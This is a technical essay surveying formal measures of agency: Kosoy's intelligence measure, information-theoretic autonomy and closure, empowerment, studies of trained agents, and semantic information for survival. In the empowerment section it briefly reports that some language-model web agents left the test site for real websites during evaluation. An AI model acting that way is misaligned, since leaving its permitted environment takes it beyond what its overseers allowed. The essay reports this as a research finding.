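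*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes a narrower conjecture, in which the prior is known. If the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the functions should be *locally equivalent*, meaning that, near any possible history, one is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other. This conjecture is also false. A commenter asked whether the value of a strange Go position that never comes up could change from −1 to −1.01 without affecting the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was "obviously false", because one can change the utility of everything that follows an action the agent never takes.

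Another commenter found a less obvious counterexample, in which two utility functions both depend on how long a history follows a certain pattern but assign different values to the same length. Under reasonable assumptions about the prior, always taking the same action is optimal for both. Because that policy is very simple, it has a low g, so the example doesn't rule out a conjecture restricted to highly intelligent agents. The commenter found it hard to construct an example with an uncomputable policy.

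Kosoy doesn't expect every system to have a definite goal. She writes that there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, and expects the inferred goal to become stable only as g becomes large.

### Agents as part of the physical world

The definitions so far assume a clear boundary between the agent and its environment. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, drops this assumption and describes the agent as a program that the physical universe may or may not be running. The theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. According to AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, such an agent maximises its worst-case expected utility, as if an adversary picked a distribution from the set.

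In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define the intelligence of a program G as

g(G) = −log Pr[ a random policy's loss ≤ the loss of G's own policy ]

Loss is the negative of utility, and the random policy comes from a baseline distribution that favours simple policies. The measure is optimisation power applied to policies. If a 500-bit program does as well as G, a random draw picks it with probability around 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, so g is at most about 500 bits. The modeller chooses the prior and the loss function, and the formula doesn't subtract their complexity. The measure therefore scores ability at a stated goal, without searching for the goal that fits best.

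The score also depends on the program's source code, so the theory can distinguish "maximise my own happiness" from "maximise Alice's happiness". An uncomputable agent like AIXI has no source code, so its score is undefined, and no agent has an infinite g. Kosoy and Appel expect finite scores can be arbitrarily high, because a program could read its own code and search for a nearly optimal policy, but they list the proof as future work.

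The theory restricts which goals an agent can have. Roughly, running more computations can never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome. People can easily imagine worlds they would consider worse than nothing, and Kosoy and Appel call the restriction odd. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

Kosoy wants to use the measure to find agents. The physicalist theory would determine which computations the universe is running, and ADAM would determine which of them are agents and what they want. An AI system could then identify its user and pursue the user's goals. The plan is still informal, and Kosoy doesn't know how it would work out for humans.

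The plan raises the question of whether agency depends only on behaviour. The original g depends only on behaviour, since its only input is the policy. But if an agent can use a computer, its policy includes which programs it chooses to run, and Kosoy suggests that these choices reflect something like its conscious thoughts. Two agents that act alike in the outside world could then differ in g.

### Bounds on g, and what a high score means

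Neither Kosoy's original definition nor *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a value of g for an actual agent. Upper bounds are easy to find, because any program that reproduces an agent's behaviour provides one. In the unbounded version, g is at most about 400,000 bits for the chess network that 50,000 bytes of code can train.

For a machine with n internal states, the upper bound on g is roughly proportional to n log n. A mouse with ten internal states, two possible observations and two possible moves has a rule with 20 entries. Each entry is one of 20 combinations of next state and move, so the rule takes about 86 bits, and g can exceed this only by a constant. Kosoy asked whether any machines come close to the bound. A commenter suggested a much lower bound, based on a short program that tries every machine up to a given size and imitates the best. Kosoy replied that no program can determine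 which machine is best, because this involves the Solomonoff prior.

Lower bounds are much harder, since they require showing that no simpler policy does as well. In the unbounded version they are also limited by Chaitin's proof that a consistent system of axioms can't prove that any particular object has a Kolmogorov complexity above a certain limit. A high g implies a high complexity, so the same axioms can't prove that a particular program's g is much above that limit, even though they may prove that such programs exist. Counting computation as part of complexity avoids this obstacle, but a lower bound then requires a proof that no algorithm using little computation plays as well, and such proofs are notoriously difficult.

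A thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 20 degrees has a g near zero, and so does a mouse that always goes to the cheese, because very simple programs can match their performance. A clumsy agent that does its best at a hard task also scores low if a simple program can match its results. So g measures competence at problems that are harder to solve than to state, and it requires a goal only because competence must be at something. A high score would be good evidence that a system pursues a goal effectively, but a low score doesn't show that it has no goal.

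## Autonomy as independence from the environment

Complex-systems researchers have proposed measures of how much of a system's future comes from the system itself rather than from its surroundings. These measures don't use a utility function. In *Autonomy*, Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008) called their version tentative and were surprised that so few people had tried to quantify such a basic concept.

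They begin by dividing the world into a system, with state S_n at step n, and an environment, with state E_n. The simplest measure is the mutual information between one state of the system and the next:

A* = I(S_{n+1}; S_n)

A system scores high if its state varies and each state is a good guide to the next. But a weather vane does well by this standard. Suppose the wind blows from the east or the west equally often, and keeps its direction from one minute to the next 98% of the time. The vane points wherever the wind blew a minute ago, so its positions are as predictable as the wind's, and A* is 0.86 bits. To remove what the environment contributes, one can condition on the environment's recent history:

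A_m = I(S_{n+1}; S_n | E_n, E_{n−1}, …, E_{n−m})

An observer who knows the present wind already knows where the vane will point next, so its A_0 is zero.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A_m when the environment drives the system and the system can't influence the environment. They recommend A* when the system fully controls its environment, because conditioning on the environment would then subtract regularities that the system produced.

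### A clock, a copier and an adder

Three systems, each with states 0 and 1, show how the measures behave. The environment of each is a fair coin tossed at every step, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0. The clock changes state at every step, regardless of the toss. The copier takes the value of the latest toss. The adder adds the toss to its state modulo 2, so it changes state on heads and keeps its state on tails.

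| System | A* (bits) | A_0 (bits) | Information flowing in from the coin (bits) | NTIC (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adder | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The clock's present state determines its next state, whether or not the observer sees the coin. The copier's present state is the result of an old toss, which doesn't help predict the next toss. The adder's present state alone doesn't help predict its next state, because the coin determines whether the state changes. But an observer who has seen the coin needs the present state to work out the next one.

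The clock gets its full bit only if the observer doesn't know what time it is. An observer who knows that the clock started at 0 can work out its state at step 100, which leaves no uncertainty to reduce. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, avoid this problem by taking the probability of each state to be the share of time the system spends in it over the long run.

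The length of the history also affects the measure. If a device stores the last two tosses, half of its next state is already in its present state, so A_0 is 1 bit. Conditioning on one more toss gives A_1 = 0, because the device only remembers what the environment did. A summary by Bertschinger (2009) reports a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, asks whether memory of the environment should count towards autonomy or against it. There are reasons for both answers. A person who acts on what they learned yesterday seems more autonomous than one who only reacts to the present moment, but a measure that conditions on a long enough history would not count this as autonomy.

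### Why the credit can't be divided cleanly

The last column of the table comes from splitting up everything that the present says about the system's next state. There are two ways to do it:

I(S_{n+1}; S_n, E_n) = A* + I(S_{n+1}; E_n | S_n) = A_0 + I(S_{n+1}; E_n)

The first split gives the system credit for whatever its own state can predict, and the environment gets the remainder. That remainder is the information flowing in. If it is zero, the system is *informationally closed*. The clock is closed in a trivial way, because it has nothing to do with the coin. A more interesting system would be closed even though its state is related to its environment, because it already contains whatever the environment could tell it. *Non-trivial informational closure* (NTIC) is meant to capture this:

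NTIC = I(S_{n+1}; E_n) − I(S_{n+1}; E_n | S_n) = A* − A_0

Albantakis notes that a high NTIC doesn't guarantee that little information flows in from the environment. The weather vane has an NTIC of 0.86 bits, but 0.14 bits still flow in at each step because the wind may have changed.

For the adder, NTIC is negative because of *synergy*, which is information that two sources provide together and neither provides alone. The coin and the adder's present state each say nothing about its next state, but together they determine it. *Partial information decomposition* divides the total into synergy, information that both sources share, and information unique to each. Ingel and colleagues derive these relations:

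- A* = shared + unique to the system
- A_0 = synergy + unique to the system
- NTIC = shared − synergy

The clock's bit is unique to the system, the copier's is unique to the environment, and the adder's is entirely synergistic. If the environment alternates between 0 and 1 instead of following a coin, and the system copies it, the bit is entirely shared. This follower has an A* of 1, an A_0 of 0 and an NTIC of 1.

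Most systems mix all four parts, so the mutual informations give only three equations for four unknowns, and researchers disagree about how to choose a fourth equation. Ingel and colleagues suggest that autonomy is more often about information that only the system has, which would mean leaving synergy out. The adder would then have no autonomy, even though changing its present state at any step would change its next state. Whether to leave synergy out is a choice about what "autonomy" means, so it can't be decided from the data.

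When a system and its environment share information, the measures may not show which one drives the other. Suppose a clock switches a lamp on and off, and the lamp is its environment. The states of the clock and lamp alternate in opposite phase, as do those of the follower and its environment, so the two records are identical. Each measure therefore gives both systems the same value, although the clock drives its environment and the follower is driven by its environment.

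Bertschinger and colleagues resolve this with a causal version of the measure, for cases where the observer knows how the parts interact. The observer sets the system's state at random, with its usual frequencies, and measures how much information the chosen state gives about the next. (Albantakis also uses a variant that sets all states equally often, because the usual frequencies depend partly on the environment.) The clock continues from whatever state the observer sets, so it keeps its 1 bit. The follower goes back to copying and gets 0. Intervening doesn't help with the adder, however. As before, its state gives no information about the next state by itself, but determines it when combined with the coin. Even though the observer knows the whole mechanism, there is still no fact about which input the information comes from.

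Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, repeat the original work's suggestion that NTIC may capture an abstract kind of modelling that doesn't require explicit representations inside the system. They examine it for a Bayesian learner, which is naturally described as having a model because it infers the distribution behind its data. But the follower gets the highest NTIC possible for a two-state system by repeating what it has just received. So if NTIC does capture a kind of modelling, that kind includes merely copying the environment, as a mirror does.

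### Where the system ends

All these scores depend on where the observer draws the boundary between the system and its environment. The follower has no causal autonomy on its own, but together with its alternating environment it has 1 bit. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues' thermostat fails their test for agency on its own but passes when it is combined with its engineers.

Bertschinger and colleagues explored the problem by evaluating their measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders in the Game of Life, and an automaton that Varela, Maturana and Uribe built in 1974 as a model of living organisation. The boundary between system and environment isn't obvious in any of the last three. For example, an agent's location might belong to the agent or to the world. Ingel and colleagues used location as the agent's state in a similar setting and found the results hard to interpret.

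The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. If the system is a fixed block of cells, the glider soon leaves it. If the boundary moves with the glider, the state cycles through four shapes, and on an otherwise empty grid A* is 2 bits, as for a clock with four positions. But an observer has to recognise the glider before moving the boundary with it. In the automaton of Varela and colleagues, a membrane decays and is rebuilt from inside, so a list of its particles soon goes out of date.

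*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives a formal condition for a proper boundary between an agent and its environment in worlds like the Game of Life. It treats the agent as an automaton running inside such a world. If the places where the automaton touches the rest of the world are exactly its inputs and outputs, it is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable MDP. An observer can use this condition to check whether a proposed boundary is proper, which is easier than finding one.

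Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, ask how visitors to another planet could pick out the living individuals without knowing what life there looks like. They propose that an individual is whatever carries information from its past into its future. Individuality is then a matter of degree, and one individual can contain others, as a colony contains ants. They call A* organismal individuality and A_0 colonial individuality. They measure how far the environment determines the system by the information that flows from the environment into it.

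The procedure starts with a small system and adds variables one at a time. If A* rises and the inflow falls, the new variable is probably part of the individual. For example, suppose two cells start in independent random states and swap them at every step. One cell alone has an A* of 0 and an inflow of 1 bit, because its next state is always the other cell's current state. The pair has an A* of 2 bits and no inflow. Adding a coin to the pair changes neither value, so the procedure leaves the coin out.

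Searching every possible boundary quickly becomes infeasible as the number of variables grows. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) points out that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 cells. Adding variables to the system one at a time avoids most of this search, but it may stop too early if two variables are only useful together.

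A worse difficulty, which Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge, is that A* and A_0 never fall when the system grows, so these measures can't determine a precise boundary without a penalty for size. An earlier version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), says that adding a second animal's limbs to an individual is unlikely to improve prediction. That may be true for prediction of the first animal, but the second animal's limbs are also predictable, and A* includes their predictability.

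I doubt that a penalty for size is enough. Adding an unrelated clock to the pair of swapping cells raises A* from 2 bits to 3. The pair and the clock each contribute 1 bit per variable, so any flat penalty per variable that admits the pair also admits the clock. But the pair's cells predict nothing separately and 2 bits together, while the clock adds only the 1 bit it has by itself. Albantakis describes a family of integration measures that compare a whole with its parts in this way, and they seem better suited to telling the two cases apart.

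*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (2025) applies the theory to groups of species and does require a comparison with parts. A group counts as an individual only if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts can, and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. A* alone can't meet the second condition, because adding to the group never lowers it.

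Krakauer and colleagues also simulated a system and its environment, each a single two-state unit, with adjustable links between them. As the system came to depend more on the combination of its own state and the environment's, individuality shifted from organismal to colonial, much as it did between the clock and the adder. When the environment had a memory and strongly influenced the system, A* was high while A_0 and the inflow were low. Krakauer and colleagues interpret this as the system adapting to its environment and internalising information. A weather vane in a steady wind has the same profile, so these values alone are not enough to establish adaptation.

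Ikegami, Kojima and Kashiwagi (2026), in *Community First Theory*, measured NTIC in 105 living cells of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled swimmer. They used a cell's kinetic energy as the system and the average kinetic energy of its siblings as the environment. They classified a cell as information-closed if its motion was correlated with its siblings' but its NTIC was indistinguishable from zero. Halfway between divisions, 27% of cells met this definition, compared with 1% just after a division. Closure originally meant that no information flows in, a definition that Ikegami and colleagues reject as mere isolation.

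This definition makes closure easy to find by accident. In the middle phase, a cell's own past provided an average of 0.94 bits of information about its next state, and its siblings provided 0.05. NTIC can't exceed the siblings' contribution, so the classification depends on hundredths of a bit, and failing to detect a quantity that small is weak evidence that it is absent.

### Empowerment

Autonomy concerns what a system does to itself. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, concerns what it can do to the world, as far as it can observe the results. It treats the link between actions and later observations as a communication channel, and equals that channel's capacity:

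empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here, A is a fixed-length sequence of actions, O is what the system observes afterwards, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each sequence. A mouse that can step left or right, and sees where it ends up, has 1 bit of empowerment. On ice, where it slips to the other side one time in ten, it has 0.53 bits. With two reliable steps in an open corridor, it can end up in three places, so it has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. In a cage too small to move in, it has 0 bits.

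Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, so it doesn't depend on what the mouse actually does. A mouse that always goes to the cheese, one that always goes left and one that flips a coin all have the same empowerment in the same corridor. Empowerment therefore measures how much a system can influence its environment, and a prisoner who badly wants to escape can have very little of it.

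In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) uses empowerment in this sense, to test whether a system affects the outside world, and explicitly draws no conclusion about goals. In small simulated worlds, a system with only one available action had 0 bits of empowerment. A system driven by an outside schedule also had 0 bits under the correct model, but appeared to have 1 bit if the modeller mistook the schedule for the system's own choices. Here too, the measurement is meaningful only if the boundary between the system and its environment is drawn correctly. The result also depends on which features of the world count as outcomes and how many steps ahead the modeller looks.

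Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, connects empowerment with goals much more closely. Kapelko defines an agent by a balance between curiosity and a drive to maximise empowerment, and holds that this drive provides goal-directedness, but concedes that the definition has rather weak formal grounds. Seeking empowerment is also different from having a lot of it, which could just as easily be luck. A system that keeps moving to places where it has more options may well have a goal, or several goals that more options would serve. A modeller could test whether a system seeks empowerment by using empowerment as the utility function in MEG, with the system's choices as the evidence.

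### Autonomy without a goal

The clock has the highest autonomy a two-state system can have on both measures, but there is no reason to think that it wants anything. A mouse that alternates between left and right, wherever the cheese is, behaves like the clock. It has 1 bit of autonomy, but it finds the cheese half the time, so its MEG toward cheese is zero. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is a copier that copies the cheese's side instead of a coin. If its state is just its last move, its autonomy is zero on both measures, although its MEG toward cheese is at its maximum.

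A real mouse's hunger, habits and memory would probably give it some autonomy, but the score would then reflect how much its inner states vary and persist, regardless of what they are for.

The causal version makes the separation clearer. If someone sets the clock one step wrong, it will still be one step wrong a year later, and it scores well because its later states preserve the change. A perfect thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees however far someone pushes the temperature away. If it does so within one step, the room's next temperature carries no information about the last, so the heated room, taken as the system, has an A* of zero. Correcting disturbances is one of the more convincing signs of a goal, and here it removes the information that A* measures. The 2014 version of the individuality theory lists such error correction as a requirement for individuals, but adds it separately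 because the measures don't detect it.

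## Autonomy measured in trained and evolved agents

Two small studies computed these measures for agents that had learned or evolved to do a task. Both are old by machine learning standards, but they still seem to be the most direct tests of whether A_0 and A* rise as an agent improves.

Ingel and colleagues trained two agents by reinforcement learning and split their scores with partial information decomposition, which required a fourth equation to separate the unique, shared and synergistic parts. A common choice, described in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026), is to measure how much information each source alone provides about the target and count the smaller amount as shared. Ingel and colleagues mainly used another rule, BROJA, which defines the unique part as the smallest conditional mutual information among all joint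 distributions that preserve each source's own relation to the target.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese, and a coin toss decides the cheese's side each time. The mouse also has a clock in its head that alternates between 0 and 1 and affects nothing. The mouse's state consists of its last move and the clock's reading. The old state gives 1 bit of information about the new state (the clock's reading), and the cheese's side gives another (the move). BROJA counts the first bit as unique to the mouse and the second as unique to the environment, which seems right. The minimum rule counts one bit as shared and the other as synergy, just because the two amounts are equal. Riedl and Rosas note that some of the requirements behind the competing rules are incompatible, so no rule suits every purpose. Ingel and colleagues got similar results when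 they repeated their analysis with a different rule.

### Collecting food

The first agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid where food can appear in any corner. It earns 10 points for reaching the food and loses 1 for each move. At each step, the food may vanish, with a probability of 0.04 or 0.1. The agent learned by policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of every situation and switching to better actions.

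Ingel and colleagues knew all the transition probabilities, so they could calculate how often each situation occurs in the long run. For example, with no agent to eat it, food vanishes with probability 0.1 at each step, and when the grid is empty, food appears in each of the four corners with probability 0.2. Arrivals and departures balance when each corner has food twice as often as the grid is empty, so the grid is empty one ninth of the time. The full calculation does the same for every combination of food position and agent state, where the agent's state is the set of corners it may be heading for. Multiplying these long-run frequencies by the transition probabilities gives all the probabilities needed to compute the measures. If the agent can settle into separate routines, the result also depends on where it starts. Random starting states changed the scores considerably in the first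 half of training.

Shared information and NTIC rose during training. A* and A_0 rose for much of it but fell near the end, and A_0 was almost zero when the agent was most successful. When food vanishes slowly, the best policy is always to go after it, and the fully trained agent had zero unique information. Its destination essentially copies the food's position, so its A* mainly reflects how long food stays in one place.

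### Remembering a pattern

The second agent must reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, 2, 1, 1. In each repetition the pattern is hidden with probability h, and when it is hidden the agent must rely on a small recurrent memory. Ingel and colleagues trained the agent by deep reinforcement learning, with 11 values of h and 30 random initialisations for each. Every 100 training steps they froze the agent, recorded 600 time steps, sorted the memory's values into 15 bins and estimated the probabilities by counting.

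An agent that always answers 1 is right two thirds of the time, and one run with h = 0.9 began at roughly that success rate. As the agent in that run approached a perfect score, its shared information and NTIC also rose. Across all runs, shared information tracked success more closely when the pattern was hidden more often.

At the end of training, agents that rarely saw the pattern had a lower A_0 in bits than agents that usually saw it. But their A_0 was a larger share of the total information that the memory and environment together gave about the memory's next state, because that total was lower by an even greater proportion. Whether harder memory tasks produced more autonomy therefore depends on whether A_0 is measured in bits or as a share of that total.

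Ingel and colleagues also tested whether unique information predicts how well an agent copes with misleading observations, by swapping visible symbols with probability 0.2. Unique information measured without this noise correlated with success under it, more strongly at high values of h. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because at h = 0.9 the agent sees only one symbol in ten. The noise therefore changed only 2% of its observations, and success with noise was probably almost the same as success without it. The comparison also mixes agents from all stages of training, and both quantities may simply increase with training.

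In another test, the pattern was changed to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and produced the old one when they couldn't. None of the information measures had an interesting relation to success.

### Networks evolved to follow a path

Albantakis compared many measures on networks with at most four hidden units, each either on or off. Simulated evolution shaped both the networks' wiring and the logic of each unit. The networks had to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. In the easy version, the symbols always mean the same thing. In the two harder versions, which have two or four possible symbols, the meanings change from trial to trial, so it helps to remember which symbol means left. Albantakis ran evolution 50 times for each version. All 50 final networks completed every path in the easy version, but only 31 did with two possible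 symbols and 16 with four.

The table compares these 97 successful networks. A network counts as recurrent if at least two hidden units influence each other in a loop. Otherwise it counts as feed-forward, even if it has units that feed back into themselves.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| A_m, given the last four sensor readings | Near 0 bits in the easy task and about 1 bit in the harder ones, with little variation within a task |
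| A* | Different averages in all three tasks, with the highest values in recurrent networks |
| A_m under intervention | Higher in the harder tasks, with wide variation within each |
| Hidden units' share in causing the motor outputs | Wide variation within every task |
| Integrated information | Zero in every feed-forward network |

These networks are deterministic, so A_m equals the uncertainty that remains about a network's state once its recent inputs are known. The one bit probably records which symbol means left. A_m therefore shows what the task required the network to store, but very little about how the network is built.

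The interventional version also covers states that never occur during the task, so it can reveal differences in construction that never show up in use. Suppose a network has a memory unit that keeps whatever value it is given, but is always 0 during the task. The recorded activity shows no information in that unit. If an experimenter sets it to 0 half the time and 1 the other half, it preserves the difference, which adds 1 bit. The two versions of A_m had a correlation of 0.70.

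*Integrated information*, or Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness. It measures how much the parts of a system constrain each other in ways that disappear when the system is cut at its weakest point. A feed-forward network can always be divided into two parts so that one has no influence on the other. Cutting the network in that direction changes nothing, so Φ is zero however well the network performs. Albantakis found no clear relation between Φ and the measures of informational closure.

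In the two studies, autonomy scores seem to depend more on how much a task rewards memory than on how well an agent performs it. All 50 networks that solved the easy task had almost no autonomy by the recorded measure, as did the best food collector.

The second study nearly shows that systems with identical behaviour can have different scores, but its successful networks used different strategies, and two of them ignored the turn symbols. The mouse with a clock in its head does show this for A* and A_0, because it behaves exactly like the same mouse without the clock but scores 1 bit on both measures instead of 0. For integrated information, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives an example of two computers with equivalent behaviour, one scoring 391.25 and the other less than 6 in the theory's own unit. Albantakis accepts that autonomy depends on how a system does what it does.

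### Larger agents

Nobody appears to have repeated either study on large modern agents, but researchers have applied related measures. In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) trained agents on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used *integrated information decomposition*, which splits A* further by whether parts of the system can predict its future or only the whole can, and their score counts only the latter.

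They summarised the score's path over training by features such as its trend and peaks, and tested whether these features changed in the direction associated with higher reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, this alignment was 0.99 for the pendulum, 0.35 for a two-legged walker and −0.95 for Crafter. Simpler statistics, such as the entropy of the network's activity, aligned about equally well. With data from the first fifth of training, the score predicted final reward better than any single one of these statistics in all six tasks, but the statistics combined predicted it better than the score in four.

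Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, added untrained networks as a control. The agents learned to predict a small grid without any reward. Their recurrent memory scored 1.42 on average after training, but networks with random weights scored 2.98. Shuffling the order of the trained memory's states removed 99.4% of its score, so the measure does detect structure in time, but a recurrent network has plenty of such structure before it learns anything. Pae found that training changed the composition of the score, moving the part in which the whole predicts the whole from negative to slightly positive.

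*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applied the same kind of decomposition to pairs of attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different parts of a text, and got a different result. According to Riedl and Rosas's summary, synergy was concentrated in the middle layers, a pattern absent in untrained models. Disabling the synergistic heads also harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling other heads did. These results show how a model distributes its processing but don't measure how independent it is of its surroundings.

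Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the empowerment of agents that browse websites and use tools in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Unlike the original measure, their version depends on the actions an agent actually chooses, so an agent that always does the same thing in a given state scores zero. They gave the agents many different goals and left the goal out of the state, so a capable agent's actions in a given state still varied.

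For four models from 2024 and 2025, the score correlated strongly with reward in three of four web domains. In one exception, a model scored high on Reddit tasks partly because 40% of its runs left the test site for real websites. In another, smaller models scored higher at customer service in a simulated shop because they invented invalid tool calls, which produced a variety of error messages. These models influenced what happened next, but not in a way that served the task.

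### Estimating information from limited data

Information measures need probabilities, which most of these studies had to estimate from recorded samples. In the pattern task, 15 memory bins before and after each step and six environment states make 1,350 combinations, more than twice the number of recorded steps. If the memory jumped at random among all the bins and the pattern was hidden half the time, the true A_0 would be zero, but estimating it from counts would give about 1.4 bits. A trained memory probably visits far fewer combinations, so the actual error should be smaller.

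Estimating probabilities is much harder for a simulated robot. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) studied 21 agents trained to run in HalfCheetah, where 40 numbers describe each step. Dividing each number's range into three bins gives about 10¹⁹ combinations, but they estimated probabilities from windows of only 300 steps. They grouped the numbers by body part to make estimation easier, but even four bins made the estimates unreliable.

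Their score divides the information that observation and action give about the outcome by the sum of the entropies of all three. It averaged 0.33, which they interpret as a cost of agency. I think this may be an artefact. If no observation, action or outcome repeats within a window, counting gives each an entropy of log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and the information is also 8.2 bits. The score is then exactly one third, whatever the agent does. Without an action term, the same arithmetic gives one half, close to the 0.48 they report for a double pendulum. Grouping makes repeats more likely, so this may not be the whole explanation, but they would need to rule it out.

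When states are continuous, A* partly reflects the choice of bins, and more data doesn't fix this. For example, a dial that stays wherever someone sets it has an A* of log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits with 15 equally common bins and 4.9 bits with 30, and the value grows without limit as the bins get finer.

Pigozzi and Levin avoid bins by assuming that the variables are jointly Gaussian, so that the mutual information depends only on the correlation ρ:

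I = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

The formula converts a correlation of 0.9 to 0.83 nats. But if the next value is the square of the present one, and positive and negative values are equally likely, the correlation is zero and the formula does not detect the dependence. They also reduced 64 network units to two averages, because the full decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable as variables are added. Riedl and Rosas put the limit at about five variables. Integrated information is no easier to compute. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, stopped at four binary nodes because the standard versions take so much computation.

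Text is also difficult because two different sentences can describe the same state. When Song and colleagues reworded the observations in a small grid, counting was typically off by 0.30 bits, while their neural network, which learns to treat similar descriptions alike, was typically off by 0.05 bits. But their method sometimes gives negative averages, and true mutual information can't be negative.

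Neural estimators have improved since 2022, when Ingel and colleagues had no convenient way to decompose continuous variables. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) uses reversible transformations, which preserve mutual information, to make the data closer to Gaussian. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports reliable estimates on synthetic data with 500 dimensions and as few as 256 samples, provided only a few underlying factors link the variables.

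High scores remain hard to measure. One common method trains a network to pick a sample's true partner from a list of candidates, and its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the list's length. A score of 20 bits therefore needs a list of about a million candidates. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) finds that the data this family of methods requires also grows exponentially with the score, and that no estimator is best overall.

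## Information that a system needs in order to survive

The autonomy measures can give a clock their top score because they don't account for what a system's states are for. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use survival as the purpose. They define *semantic information* as the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs to survive. Ordinary measures such as mutual information count every correlation between the system and its environment, whether or not it matters to the system.

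One test is to break the correlations between a system and its surroundings and see whether it survives less well. If someone swaps a large number of rocks between fields, about as many crumble over the next year as would have crumbled anyway. If hurricanes over the warm Caribbean trade places, they are about as strong an hour later as they would have been. But if birds that remember where they hid food for the winter trade forests, more of them starve within the year because their memories are now wrong. By this test, the birds have information that helps them survive, and the rocks and hurricanes have almost none.

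### From scrambling to a score

The formal version has five steps:

1. Divide the world into a system and an environment. Choose a timescale τ and a starting distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of system state and environment state.
2. Choose a *viability function* V, a number for how well the system is continuing to exist at a given time.
3. Run the system and environment forward to time τ and compute V.
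4. Start again with the correlations scrambled. Each state of the system and each state of the environment is as common as before, but they are paired at random. Run the same dynamics and compute V again.
5. Subtract the second result from the first. The difference is the *value of information*.

Scrambling all the correlations between a system and its environment shows whether they matter, but not which ones do. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has 1 bit of information about which of two places has food, and 1,000 bits about its environment that make no difference to its survival. Scrambling everything destroys all 1,001 bits.

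They therefore also scramble in part. The modeller sorts the environment's states into groups, and the system loses the ability to tell apart states in the same group. If φ(y) is the group that contains y, the scrambled system starts in state x with probability

p̂(x | y) = p(x | φ(y))

The *optimal intervention* is the grouping that preserves the least mutual information without changing viability. The mutual information it preserves is the *amount of semantic information*, because any further scrambling would change viability. The *semantic efficiency* is this amount divided by the original mutual information. In the example, the amount is 1 bit and the efficiency is about 0.1%.

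For V, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

V = Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the system is in state x at time τ. The reason is that an organism can function in only a tiny fraction of the states its matter could be in. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have around 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for each one that makes a living cell. If entropy is high, the probability is spread over many states, so little of it can fall on the few viable ones. For example, if a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which 2¹⁰ are viable, and its entropy is 91 bits, the chance that it is in a viable state is at most about 10%.

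The reverse doesn't hold, as they acknowledge, since a system can have low entropy and still not be in a viable state. A mouse in a freezer, for example, has lower entropy than a living mouse. A more direct measure would be the probability that the system is in a viable state, but this requires a list of viable states, which nobody has even for *E. coli*.

### Five places to look for food

Kolchinsky and Wolpert work through a small model in which food is at one of five locations in a row, each equally likely. The agent starts in the middle, at location 3, with a target that matches the food's true location. At each step it moves towards its target, and it eats if it is within one location of the food. If it goes five steps without eating, it dies. The timescale is also five steps.

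The agent starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information about the food. But food at location 2, 3 or 4 is already within reach, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. The optimal intervention puts these locations in one group and leaves 1 and 5 on their own. The groups have probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the information left is

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.44 + 0.93 = 1.37 bits

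The efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6. The method also gives each state a meaning, which is the distribution over environments given that state after the optimal intervention. Targets 2, 3 and 4 all mean "the food is at 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability".

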